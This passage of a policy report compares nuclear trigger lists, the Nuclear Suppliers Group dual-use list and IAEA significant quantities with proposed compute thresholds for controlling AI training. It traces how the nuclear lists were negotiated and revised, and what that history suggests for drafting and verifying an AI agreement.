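# Nuclear trigger lists and IAEA significant quantities as models for an AI compute threshold

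## What a control threshold does

A control threshold is a figure or a list that determines which activities a law or treaty covers. Governments have used such thresholds in nuclear agreements since the early 1970s to regulate trade in equipment, plan inspections and cap the size of test explosions. In the 2020s, legislators and researchers began to write similar thresholds for artificial intelligence, most of them based on the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act has one, and an American executive order of October 2023 had one until the next administration revoked the order.

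No treaty governs AI training. If states agreed to control the most dangerous training, they would have to define which training counts, using terms that a developer could apply to a planned project and an inspector could check afterwards. People who work on this problem look to nuclear practice largely because there is so much of it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counted more than fifty years of international monitoring and over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements, compared with only two major ones in the rest of arms control since the Second World War. Baker also found the tasks similar, since both kinds of agreement have to bind companies as well as governments, protect secrets, withstand well-resourced cheats and track goods with ordinary civilian uses across whole countries. But AI security ranked fairly low among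 states' priorities in 2023, so Baker expected them to accept less cost and intrusion for it.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, is the institution mentioned most often in these discussions. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which Maas and Villalobos sorted proposals for international AI bodies into seven models. The IAEA was among the most frequent examples for the model in which the body enforces restrictions.

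### The nuclear agreements

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The others have promised never to make or acquire nuclear weapons but keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

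Each non-nuclear-weapon state backs up that promise by accepting safeguards, which are the accounting, inspection and monitoring the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The state signs its own agreement with the IAEA, which negotiates from a model text, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). The NPT itself specifies no amounts of material, so the numbers come from the model text and the IAEA's working documents.

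Under Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may not supply nuclear material to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material. The same condition applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing the more sensitive kinds of nuclear material. The drafters did not define the quoted phrase, but two groups of exporting governments have since done so.

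Fifteen states began meeting informally in Vienna in 1971, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on what the phrase covered and on export conditions that would be fair to commercial competitors. Their conclusions, which the IAEA circulated in 1974, became known as a trigger list because exporting a listed item "triggers" safeguards. The group became known as the Zangger Committee and had 39 members in March 2026, according to its working paper in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

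The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) first met in 1975, the year after India exploded a nuclear device. It has 48 participating governments, according to its description of itself in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). The NSG has its own trigger list and a list of dual-use items, which are goods with ordinary industrial uses that could also make a major contribution to a nuclear weapons programme. Neither group's decisions are legally binding. Each government writes the lists into its own export law and decides on licence applications itself.

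### Plutonium, uranium and enrichment

Safeguards apply mainly to two metals, uranium and plutonium. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, which are atoms of the same element that differ slightly in mass. About 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, whose atoms split readily and can sustain a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which does neither. Enrichment means both the share of uranium-235 in uranium and the industrial process that raises this share. The IAEA's 2022 *Safeguards Glossary* defines uranium enriched to 20 percent or more as high-enriched uranium (HEU) and enriched uranium below that level as low-enriched uranium (LEU).

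Plutonium occurs in nature only in traces. It forms in a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and an operator who wants to separate it must extract it from the used fuel. The IAEA classes plutonium and highly enriched uranium (HEU) as "direct use" material because someone could make an explosive from either without further enrichment or more time in a reactor. Low-enriched uranium (LEU) would need one of those steps first.

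Inspectors can weigh these materials and analyse samples of them, so the model agreement is based on accountancy. For each defined area of a plant, the IAEA compares the recorded amount of material with its own measurements and reports how much is unaccounted for.

### Training compute

Current AI models consist largely of a very large set of numbers called parameters. Developers train a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters, sometimes on many thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses a hundred times as much compute as one of 10²² FLOP.

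FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measures the speed of the hardware that does it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. Its unit is Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs 989 trillion operations a second at the numerical precision the draft specifies. Sixteen of these chips running at full speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in roughly a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. A limit on the size of unmonitored chip clusters therefore also limits, in practice, the size of a secret training run.

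Scher and colleagues would rather restrict training according to what the finished system can do, but no one can predict that confidently before training, so they use compute as an available proxy. Algorithmic progress, meaning better methods, lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. Baker had already noted that a compute threshold would need updating for this reason.

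Compute is harder to measure than plutonium. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and finds that none has an independent technical means of verifying that a developer has reported its compute accurately or disclosed every relevant run.

### Four jobs for a figure or a list

A figure or list in an agreement can trigger a legal duty, set how thoroughly inspectors check, exempt trivial cases, or define what is forbidden. Because people call all four "thresholds", they can easily take a number set for one purpose and use it for another.

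The trigger lists determine which exports require safeguards. When a company wants to export even one listed machine for an enrichment plant, its government may approve the sale only if safeguards will apply to the material that the plant handles. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses a compute threshold in a similar way. A government would have to report any training run above 10²² FLOP to an international technical body before the run began, and hand over the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the total compute. On-site inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) has a lighter version, in which a developer submits a run above the threshold to an independent risk assessor beforehand and need not give notice of a smaller one. In both versions, the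 developer must know in advance whether a project will exceed the threshold. Compute suits that requirement fairly well, since developers can estimate it from their plans.

Inspectors never have enough staff to examine everything with equal care. To decide how much checking a nuclear facility needs, the IAEA uses the significant quantity (SQ), the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out the making of a nuclear explosive. Under its standard criteria, the IAEA does enough checking at a facility to conclude that no one has diverted one SQ or more during an accounting period. *The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes a similar role for a compute threshold. Operators of AI hardware would already be filing scheduled reports, and a run above an internationally agreed size would bring "enhanced scrutiny", as would a missed report, an odd pattern of chip use or a credible outside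 tip. The paper compares this to the IAEA's special inspections, which is slightly off because the IAEA uses those mainly when it finds a state's information inadequate, whatever the quantity of material. A run size that routinely draws more attention is closer to the SQ.

Some amounts of nuclear material are too small to be worth monitoring. At a state's request, the IAEA exempts from safeguards up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium (with an adjustment for enrichment), ten tonnes of natural uranium and twenty tonnes of thorium. From 1974, a state with less than these amounts, and with no material in a nuclear facility, could also sign a "small quantities protocol" that suspended most inspection procedures. The state had to report its imports and exports each year, but it did not have to submit an initial report on the material it held or admit inspectors, so the IAEA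 had little means of checking whether it was still under the limit. In 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors recognised this weakness and revised the standard text to bring back initial reports and access for inspections.

Scher and colleagues would exempt every training run below 10²² FLOP. They reason that a hobbyist would not cross that line by accident and that models of this size have so far appeared innocuous. Their exemption is looser than the nuclear one in two respects. First, the kilogram limit covers everything a state has exempted at any one time, whereas the FLOP limit applies to each run, so a developer could carry out any number of runs just below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists some ways developers might exploit such a gap, including distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and spreading training across reporting boundaries. Second, a state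 has to ask for the nuclear exemption, so the IAEA learns that the material exists, whereas under the draft treaty nobody would report the small runs.

Inspectors cannot approve an activity that is prohibited. In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to hold underground nuclear tests with an explosive force above 150 kilotons. Scher and colleagues cite this cap as a precedent for their own ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, though under their ban the technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes such as safety evaluation or medical technology. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), which compares eight proposals for AI agreements, separates "strict" thresholds, above which an activity is prohibited, from "regulated" ones, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the eight proposals set a strict threshold for training compute,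 and the highest is a thousand times the lowest.

### What the significant quantity is for

The NPT bars a non-nuclear-weapon state from making a weapon, but lets it own any amount of plutonium under safeguards. People often misread the significant quantity (SQ) as a legal limit or as the exact amount of material a bomb requires. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, objects to calling it either the approximate amount or the minimum amount for one weapon. The first description is close to the IAEA's own wording, and Moore accepts it as a simplification. Mistaking the SQ for a legal limit does more damage than describing the amount imprecisely.

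Safeguards apply to all nuclear material in peaceful use, even in amounts below one significant quantity (SQ), and the full procedures start once the material is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. The SQ for plutonium is 8 kilograms, but a state that owns only 3 kilograms can have at most 1 kilogram exempted and must account for the rest in grams. Diverting any amount to a weapons programme, even less than one SQ, would break the state's undertaking. The IAEA also watches for "protracted diversion", in which someone removes small amounts that add up to an SQ over an accounting period.

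Changing the SQ would change the inspectors' workload but not the legal duties of states. Moore estimates that if the IAEA cut the plutonium figure from 8 kilograms to 4, it would have to inspect about twice as often, on a budget that is already chronically short.

A negotiator who modelled a compute trigger (the amount of training compute at which treaty duties begin) on the SQ would therefore be borrowing a planning figure from a system that already has records of the material. An AI agreement would need similar records before it could use such a figure. The draft by Scher and colleagues would provide some of them through a register of every chip cluster larger than sixteen H100s, which governments would have to update at least every 90 days.

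## Trigger lists and the "especially designed or prepared" test

The significant quantity helps inspectors plan their work on material that a state has already declared. Trigger lists apply earlier, when a company asks its government for permission to export a reactor part or a machine for an enrichment plant. Officials must then decide whether the item is what Article III.2 of the NPT calls "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) for nuclear use. The suppliers who met under Claude Zangger took from 1971 to 1974 to agree on what that phrase covered, and their committee was still amending the list in November 2025.

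### The two memoranda of 1974

Zangger's group wanted common conditions of sale because a supplier that insisted on safeguards could lose orders to a rival that interpreted the treaty more loosely. According to the Zangger Committee (2026), the members reached consensus on two memoranda in 1972. In 1974, governments announced that they would apply the memoranda, and the IAEA published the texts in *Communication Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1974).

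Memorandum A covers nuclear material, meaning uranium, thorium and plutonium. Before supplying any of it to a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the NPT, a government must specify that the recipient may not divert it to nuclear explosives, and must satisfy itself that IAEA safeguards will apply by the time the material arrives. (Non-nuclear-weapon states inside the treaty have already accepted safeguards.) In any twelve months, a government can send one country less than 500 kilograms of natural uranium, 1,000 kilograms of depleted uranium and 1,000 kilograms of thorium without following this procedure. For plutonium and enriched uranium, the limit is 50 "effective grams", a unit that weights the mass by type and enrichment.

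Memorandum B lists equipment and other materials in twelve entries. Seven are for reactors and their parts: the complete reactor, its pressure vessel, refuelling machines, control rods, pressure tubes, zirconium tubes, and pumps for liquid-metal coolant. Two cover materials that some reactors need: very pure graphite, and heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The last three cover plants for reprocessing (extracting plutonium and uranium from used fuel), plants for making fuel, and equipment for separating uranium isotopes.

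Several of these entries in the first trigger list combined a named item with an amount. The list exempted reactors designed to produce no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. It covered heavy water only when exports to one country exceeded 200 kilograms of deuterium in twelve months, and graphite only above 30 tonnes. The annual amounts left a gap, because each government undertook to watch its own exports and the memorandum had no provision for adding up shipments from different suppliers. Members did exchange confidential reports every April on their exports to states outside the treaty, according to the committee's own history in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990), so they had some chance of noticing a buyer who split an order between suppliers.

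An annex clarifies the entries, but it gives the least detail on the most sensitive equipment. For reprocessing plants, it names two items, a machine that chops up used fuel and a tank for dissolving it. For isotope separation, it has one sentence, which repeats the phrase the group had met to define by covering every major piece of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for the process.

The 1974 text was also unclear about whether safeguards had to cover a listed machine as well as the nuclear material passing through it. Its general conditions of supply mention only the material, but its paragraph on direct exports requires the equipment itself to "fall under a safeguards agreement". According to an online archive's summary of a British government paper, *Pages 216-222 from FCO 177-101*, the United States once tried to raise this in the committee, but the attempt caused confusion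 and had no result. Suppliers and the IAEA generally put the equipment on the safeguards agreement's inventory anyway. The conditions that the Zangger Committee described in 2026 cover both the equipment and the material.

### A list with no status in international law

The committee's decisions do not bind its members, so each government accepted the memoranda by exchanging notes with the others, which amounted to a unilateral declaration that it would apply them. Most then sent the IAEA identical letters. Eight governments, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, dated theirs 22 August 1974, and West Germany and the Netherlands sent similar ones the same day. According to the history that the IAEA published in 1990, the understandings "have no status in international law".

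This form had advantages because no parliament had to ratify the list and the members could amend it by sending new letters. Any government could also go further than the others. Under Memorandum B, each government keeps its discretion over interpretation and its right to require safeguards on additional items, and the United States noted in its letter that it was already doing so.

But the list took its authority from the treaty, and some members thought this limited what they could put on it. In November 1977 the committee agreed to add plants that produce heavy water. Belgium, Italy and Switzerland objected that such plants fell outside Article III.2 and that listing them would modify the treaty by implication. They had a point, since the article covers equipment for processing, using or producing fissionable material, and a heavy water plant does none of these. The three governments did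 not block the change, but said they would control the plants under their separate commitments to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which did not claim to be interpreting the treaty.

### Why Britain wanted a short list

British officials reviewed the original negotiations in 1979, when they were worried about exports that the trigger list had missed. According to the summary of one of their papers, *Pages 22-28 from FCO 96991*, the United Kingdom played a large part in keeping the list as short as possible, so that it would pick out the sensitive items. The reactor components included on the list were easy to identify and essential to a reactor's operation.

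The same summary lists primary coolant pumps and shipping casks for spent fuel among the items the committee left out. A cask is easy to recognise, but a reactor can run without one, so it would fail the second of those criteria. The omission of pumps is harder to explain because the published list does include pumps for liquid metal. Presumably the negotiators excluded pumps for other coolants, such as water, which most power reactors use. They also argued over refuelling machines, pressure tubes, zirconium tubes, graphite and very small reactors, and compromised between technical considerations and what other countries would accept. They left very small reactors off the list and included the other items, most of them with a numerical threshold.

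However, I.T. Manley, head of the Atomic Energy Division at the Department of Energy, wrote in his covering letter to the paper that the committee had discussed only a few items, broadly agreed about them and finally excluded just two, according to the archive's summary in *Pages 20-21 from FCO 96991* (2023). He added that it had never considered the "grey area" goods, later called dual-use items, that were troubling officials by 1979. He doubted that a formal review of these goods would help and preferred to consider them country by country and item by item.

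A short list is easier to agree on and easier for customs officers to use. But it also reflects what the least willing supplier will accept. In *Finally a functional regime* (2025), a study that draws on British archives, Stewart found the phrase "lowest common denominator" applied to this list. According to the summary in *Page 32 from FCO 96_1386* (2023), Zangger himself told British officials at a meeting in Berne that technology had made the lists out of date and that suppliers needed a comprehensive one, including plants that convert uranium into the gas used for enrichment.

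### How the list grew

The Zangger Committee has amended the list by consensus since 1978, mostly by adding detail to the annex. The dates below are the committee's dates for when the changes were published or issued.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Heavy water production plants; a few items of enrichment equipment |
| February 1984 | More detail on enrichment by gas centrifuge |
| August 1985 | More detail on reprocessing |
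| February 1990 | Equipment for enrichment by gaseous diffusion |
| May 1992 | Specific equipment for heavy water production |
| April 1994 | Equipment for aerodynamic, chemical, laser, plasma and electromagnetic enrichment; new wording for coolant pumps |
| May 1996 | Updates and new equipment for reactors, reactor materials, fuel fabrication and heavy water |
| March 2000 | New section on uranium conversion |
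| February 2008 | More detail on isotope separation; valves for centrifuge plants |
| June 2014 | Revised list with a clearer standard of implementation |
| February 2017 | Clarifications on neutron detectors, deuterium and heavy water |
| February 2020 | Release of nuclear-grade graphite not intended for reactors; wider descriptions of some reprocessing equipment |
| November 2025 | Control of deuterium and heavy water only when for reactor use; updated text on heavy water plants |

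Additions to the list often came late. Zangger had wanted conversion plants included when he met the British, but they were not added until 2000. The committee called its April 1994 expansion of the enrichment section the most significant to date. It came three years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme, which had used electromagnetic separation, a method the 1990 list did not describe. The list also became more detailed. The reprocessing section grew from two items in 1974 to six by 1990, ranging from the chopping machines used at the start of the process to complete systems for producing plutonium metal.

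### The Nuclear Suppliers Group's list of 1978

France's absence weakened the Zangger list. France had not signed the NPT and would not join a body that existed to interpret it. After India's nuclear explosion in May 1974, the United States wanted rules that France could accept. Charles Van Doren, an American official whom Stewart quotes, told the British that it might have been wiser to draft the Zangger conclusions without tying them to the treaty.

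The suppliers who began meeting in London in 1975 took over the Zangger committee's work and quickly agreed on a list. Fifteen governments, including France, sent the guidelines to the IAEA, which published them in February 1978. Unlike the Zangger list, the new one covered technology as well as equipment. Recipients had to promise not to use what they bought in any nuclear explosive and to protect it against theft. They also could not enrich uranium above 20 percent in a supplied plant without the supplier's consent. Suppliers promised restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing equipment.

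NSG members could not agree on whether a buyer had to accept full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a state's nuclear activities and not only the imported plant. France refused, and the group stopped meeting after September 1977. Its guidelines stayed in force, but nobody updated its list. The Zangger Committee kept amending its own, so the two lists diverged even though they were meant to implement nearly the same idea. The summary in *Pages 120-132 from FCO 177-95* (2023) describes a confidential British paper, apparently from around 1990, on whether the NSG should copy those amendments. The NSG resumed its meetings in 1991, and in 2007 the Zangger Committee adopted procedures that make it easier to keep the two lists consistent.

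### What the test asks

The trigger list uses tests of both purpose and capability. The "especially designed" test depends on what the maker intended the article for, while a capability test depends on what it can physically do. The list's first entry in 1974 covered any reactor "capable of operation so as to maintain a controlled self-sustaining fission chain reaction" and did not mention the designer's intentions. A note in the annex extended this to small reactors that someone could reasonably modify to make significantly more than 100 grams of plutonium a year. A pressure vessel is covered only if its maker designed or prepared it to hold a reactor core and it can withstand the pressure of the coolant. A control rod has to meet only the purpose test.

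The word "prepared" seems to widen the test to ordinary products that someone has adapted for nuclear use. For example, nickel and aluminium oxide are common substances, and the 1990 list covers powders of them only when a producer has "especially prepared" them for making the porous barriers used in gaseous diffusion.

Officials have to infer intent from evidence such as drawings, contracts and the customer's identity. The size of the order can also help. Some stationary centrifuge parts are easy to make from ordinary materials, but a plant needs a great many of them, so the 1990 list treats quantity as "an important indication of end use" without setting a figure.

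*Revising export control lists* (Evans, 2014) compares lists of this type with "positive" lists, which define items by objective technical criteria. Exporters can check products against a positive list more easily, and it covers only what governments intend to control. But someone has to keep updating it as technology advances, and a very exact entry can reveal how to make the item. A broad list needs fewer updates and reveals less, but officials have to do more work to interpret it. Evans considers neither type objective, because experts negotiate even the precise entries with their own countries' security and trade in mind.

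Several people interpret an entry before a machine leaves the country. The exporter first decides, often with official advice, whether the product matches the entry. A licensing officer then judges the application, and a customs officer has to match the object to the licence. The United Kingdom's Export Control Joint Unit explains in *Exporting items on the 'Trigger List'* that it assesses applications with the energy department's Non-Proliferation Unit. The NSG has two handbooks, both written by American government agencies, to help members match products to entries. Neither was public when Evans wrote, and Evans suspected that governments valued some of the ambiguity in the public text.

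The NSG does not decide on licence applications collectively, according to its description of itself, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026. Two members could therefore classify the same machine differently and both still follow the guidelines.

### Why the list is only illustrative

The NSG describes its trigger list as "illustrative" and its dual-use list as definitive. The EDP phrase defines the legal category, and the trigger list's entries are examples of it. The trigger list can therefore cover a component for an enrichment process that nobody had invented in 1978, if its makers designed it for that process. The 1974 annex worked in a similar way for reactors and reprocessing plants. It drew a "functionally defined boundary" around the equipment that touches or directly controls the nuclear material, named a few items inside it, and left governments free to add others.

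This lets the list cover new technology but makes it less predictable. An exporter cannot be sure that a product is free of controls just because no entry mentions it. A compute threshold is more predictable, because a developer can tell in advance whether a planned run exceeds 10²⁴ FLOP, but it misses dangerous systems trained with less. A purpose test would also be hard to apply to AI training because developers usually build large models for many uses, although American rules for AI chips have borrowed some design-intent wording.

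Dual-use items cause the most trouble. According to the NSG's account, they "cannot be defined as EDP equipment", so they fall outside the Zangger Committee's mandate. The British paper that mentions the American attempt to widen safeguards also discusses a French proposal to expand the NSG's trigger list. The British writer could not tell whether the items in France's table were dual-use, and the committee could not properly consider them without knowing.

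### Two borderline items

Frequency changers, or inverters, supply electric motors with current at a chosen frequency. They are common in industry and are also used in lifts. Gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it at very high speed, need inverters with an unusually high output frequency. According to Stewart, British officials knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be buying inverters for an enrichment plant. Most of the goods Pakistan bought had ordinary uses, so the trigger lists did not apply to them.

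With the NSG no longer meeting, Britain brought inverters under its own export controls in 1978 and asked other manufacturing countries, one by one, to do the same. A Department of Trade official agreed reluctantly because he feared the effect on ordinary trade. He assumed that officials would refuse a licence only where the inverters "could be used and are likely to be used with gas centrifuges". That test requires both capability and probable use, regardless of the designer's intentions.

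In 1981 Britain took a proposal on centrifuge components to the Zangger Committee. The committee could deal only with items that met the EDP test, so the measures it adopted were, in Stewart's judgement, somewhat limited. For example, the 1990 list's entry for inverters covers frequency changers "especially designed or prepared" to supply centrifuge motors, and adds four performance requirements, including an output of 600 to 2,000 hertz.

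Suppose a company makes two inverters that both meet the four requirements. It builds the first to an enrichment plant's specification, so that one is on the trigger list. The second is a standard product for factory machinery, so it is not on the list, even though it would run a centrifuge equally well. If a dealer later resells the second inverter to an enrichment plant, the inverter has not changed, and a lawyer would have to argue that the dealer had somehow "prepared" it. The performance figures narrow the entry, but whether an inverter is listed still depends on its purpose. Suppliers closed this gap only in 1992, with a separate dual-use list that controls such equipment by its performance.

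The 1974 entry for nuclear-grade graphite, by contrast, defined it by purity (less than 5 parts per million of neutron-absorbing impurities, measured as boron), density and annual quantity (30 tonnes). It did not mention use, so a large order for an industrial furnace was covered just as one for a reactor was. In February 2020 the Zangger Committee removed controls on graphite not intended for reactors. It did the same for heavy water in November 2025, although its 1974 entry had already contained the words "for use in a nuclear reactor".

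For both materials, the physical figures now identify what could go into a reactor, and whether the controls apply depends on the buyer's intended use. This spares industry a good deal of paperwork, but officials have to rely on what the buyer says about its plans, which a laboratory test of the graphite cannot confirm.

### When governments change the conditions

Even a well-drafted entry does little if governments relax the conditions for supplying the item. In 1992, after France dropped its objection, the NSG agreed to supply trigger-list items to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if full-scope safeguards applied there. This ruled out most trade with India, which had not joined the NPT and did not allow inspections at some of its facilities.

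In September 2008 the NSG made an exception for India. Its policy statement lets members supply trigger-list and dual-use items to Indian civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. In return, India had agreed to separate its civil plants from its military ones, maintain its moratorium on nuclear tests, strengthen its export controls and follow the NSG guidelines. It had also promised to sign an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access so that it can look for undeclared activity. The members kept every item on the list but changed the condition for one buyer, which they could do by consensus without amending any treaty. Deciding whether to admit India to the group proved harder. The Arms Control Association's *NSG Still Mulling Indian Membership* reported that members still seemed divided after their 2012 meeting in Seattle.

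In June 2011 the NSG also tightened its conditions for transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology. For more than thirty years its guidelines had asked suppliers only to exercise restraint. Meeting in Noordwijk, the Netherlands, the group's 46 members replaced this with specific criteria for recipients, including an Additional Protocol. *New Global Rules for Sensitive Nuclear Trade* (Hibbs 2011) called the result a compromise between states that wanted to stop the spread of sensitive know-how and states that feared discrimination by the countries already doing most of the world's fuel processing. The compromise included an alternative for states with a regional system of nuclear accounting. This suited Argentina and Brazil, two NSG members that inspect each other through a joint agency, ABACC, and had not accepted the Additional Protocol. *The NSG Decision on Sensitive Nuclear Transfers*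 (Jonas, Carlson and Goorevich) examines how ABACC relates to the Additional Protocol.

The United States led the effort to get the 2011 rule. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia that the Arms Control Association's *From Rulemaker to Rulebreaker* (2026) describes as a reversal of that policy. The agreement could allow the kingdom to enrich uranium up to 20 percent and does not require an Additional Protocol. Instead, it relies on a bilateral safeguards agreement that adds inspections only at declared facilities where the two countries cooperate. The association, which campaigns for arms control, notes that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has threatened to acquire nuclear weapons if Iran does. It argues that the United States risks weakening the credibility of rules it spent years promoting.

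The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, was more favourable. On 18 November he called the inspection terms "very satisfactory", Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters, although American lawmakers had yet to approve the deal. Inspectors could arrive with as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Short notice makes it harder to hide misuse of a declared plant, but the main reason for having an Additional Protocol is to help inspectors find undeclared plants, and short notice does not help with that.

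The 2011 rule covers actual transfers of enrichment and reprocessing equipment or technology, so the agreement does not itself break it. The United States would breach the rule if it later licensed such a transfer while Saudi Arabia still met neither the Additional Protocol criterion nor its regional alternative. Other NSG governments could protest, but the group has no way to stop a sale that a member has decided to allow.

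## The dual-use list and how commercial progress erodes its figures

The trigger list could not stop a buyer from making listed equipment out of unlisted parts. Iraq did this in the 1980s with ordinary industrial goods, while it belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections of its declared nuclear material. The NSG's own history, which the IAEA circulated in May 2026, gives this as one of two reasons for creating a second list, although it refers to Iraq only as "one state party to the NPT". The other reason was that a committee at the treaty's 1990 review conference asked suppliers to coordinate their controls on items such as tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that is used in nuclear weapons but falls outside Article III.2.

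The NSG agreed on the new list at its 1992 meeting in Warsaw. Twenty-seven governments announced in identical notes that they would apply it, and the text appeared that July in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1992). VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material* counts some 65 items on the list, including lathes, furnaces, special metals, lasers, vacuum pumps and valves.

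Selling an item on this list does not trigger safeguards, since a lathe in a car factory contains no nuclear material for inspectors to account for. VCDNP's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025) explains that the guidelines give governments criteria for judging the risk that a buyer will misuse the item. A government should refuse a sale for use in nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded nuclear work, or if it sees "an unacceptable risk of diversion". Before approving a sale, it should obtain a statement of how and where the buyer will use the item, and a promise not to use it, or any copy of it, in nuclear explosives or unsafeguarded nuclear work. Members also tell each other when they refuse a licence, and have agreed not to approve the same kind of sale without first consulting the government that refused, so a buyer cannot simply go to another supplier.

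### A closed list

Unlike the trigger list, which is illustrative, the dual-use list covers only what its entries describe. According to the history circulated by the IAEA, the members word these entries narrowly to include only items that are "significant" and "controllable". The history does not define either word, but presumably an item must be of real help to a weapons programme, and suppliers must have some prospect of keeping it from a buyer.

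Most entries do this with parameters, meaning measurable properties such as strength or accuracy. An item that reaches the stated value needs a licence, whatever its maker designed it for. That includes the standard factory inverter that the trigger list doesn't cover.

An entry with no figures or conditions covers every variety of the item, so the drafters had to list exceptions. The beryllium entry has exempted emeralds and aquamarines since at least 1996, because both gems are beryllium compounds. Other notes exempt paint-spraying robots, magnets for medical scanners and the carbon dioxide lasers that factories use for cutting and welding.

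Parts are harder to deal with. A buyer could buy an unlisted machine and remove a listed component from it. In that case, governments are supposed to ask whether the component is the "principal element" of the purchase, considering its quantity, its value and the know-how involved. A buyer could also import a listed machine in pieces. On this, the 1992 text only committed each government to do what it could and to go on seeking "a workable definition for component parts". The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023) contains the same words.

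### Carbon fibre

The entry for carbon fibre shows how a figure can stay the same while the market changes. Centrifuge builders can make rotors from carbon fibre because it is strong and stiff for its weight, and the list sets a threshold for each property. A fibre needs a licence if its "specific tensile strength" is at least 23.5 × 10⁴ metres (235 kilometres) or its "specific modulus" is at least 12.7 × 10⁶ metres. Specific tensile strength is the fibre's tensile strength divided by its weight per unit of volume, which is roughly the length of fibre that could hang freely before breaking under its own weight. Specific modulus is the same calculation for stiffness.

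T700S, a standard fibre from the Japanese manufacturer Toray, goes into products such as gas tanks and sports equipment. Toray's data sheet gives a tensile strength of 4,900 megapascals, a stiffness of 230 gigapascals and a density of 1.80 grams per cubic centimetre. A cubic metre of the fibre therefore weighs about 17,650 newtons, and the calculation is:

- specific tensile strength: 4.9 × 10⁹ ÷ 17,650 ≈ 27.8 × 10⁴ metres, about 18 percent above the list's figure
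- specific modulus: 230 × 10⁹ ÷ 17,650 ≈ 13.0 × 10⁶ metres, about 3 percent above it

Ordinary aerospace fibre already met the NSG's definition when the group adopted it in 1992. Toray's T300, sold since the 1970s, has a specific modulus of about 13.3 × 10⁶ metres, which is stiff enough to qualify even though the fibre falls short on strength. World production has since grown more than tenfold, so a figure that once affected a small specialist trade now covers a common industrial material.

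The members have nevertheless kept both figures. They were the same in the IAEA's *Communications of 30 November 1995 Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1996) and in the list of July 2023, presumably because a fibre good enough for a rotor in 1992 is still good enough, however many other people now buy it. The members have instead changed other parts of the entry. By 1996 they had added fibre already coated with resin and exempted one type of treated aramid, a synthetic fibre. By 2023 they had also raised the maximum inside diameter of listed composite tubes from 400 to 650 millimetres, while limiting the entry to tubes with walls no thicker than 12 millimetres.

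### Machine tools

Weapons programmes need accurate machine tools, and so does almost every manufacturer of engines or aircraft parts. The 1992 list covered computer-controlled milling and turning machines that could position a tool to better than 6 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), and grinding machines that could position one to better than 4 micrometres. Those figures still applied in July 2023.

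Another part of the entry controls machines by their axes rather than their accuracy. Since 1992 it has covered milling machines with two or more rotary axes that move in coordination while cutting, and the 2023 text also covers machines with five coordinated axes of any kind. Five-axis machines are now common in workshops that make moulds, aircraft parts and medical implants. The NSG has exempted some of this trade. The 2023 text leaves out large milling machines with poor accuracy, lathes that cut only thin bars, and machines that can make only gears, crankshafts, cutting tools or a few similar parts.

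A figure of 6 micrometres means little without a test method, because a machine's accuracy varies with temperature and with how the tester runs it. The list therefore specifies a 1988 standard from the International Organization for Standardization, which has since revised it. The machine and the measuring equipment must stay at the same temperature for 12 hours before the test, and the equipment must be at least four times as accurate as the machine should be. Because the list keeps the old standard, changes in testing practice do not move the limit. Anyone writing a compute threshold has to settle similar details, such as which operations count and at what numerical precision.

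Governments do not have to test every machine, because a manufacturer can test five of one model and use their average accuracy for the whole model. If a model is just outside the controls, with a stated accuracy of 8 micrometres or better for milling and turning or 6 or better for grinding, the manufacturer should confirm the figure every 18 months. Governments can therefore keep watch on models that small improvements could bring under the controls.

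### Frequency changers and pressure gauges

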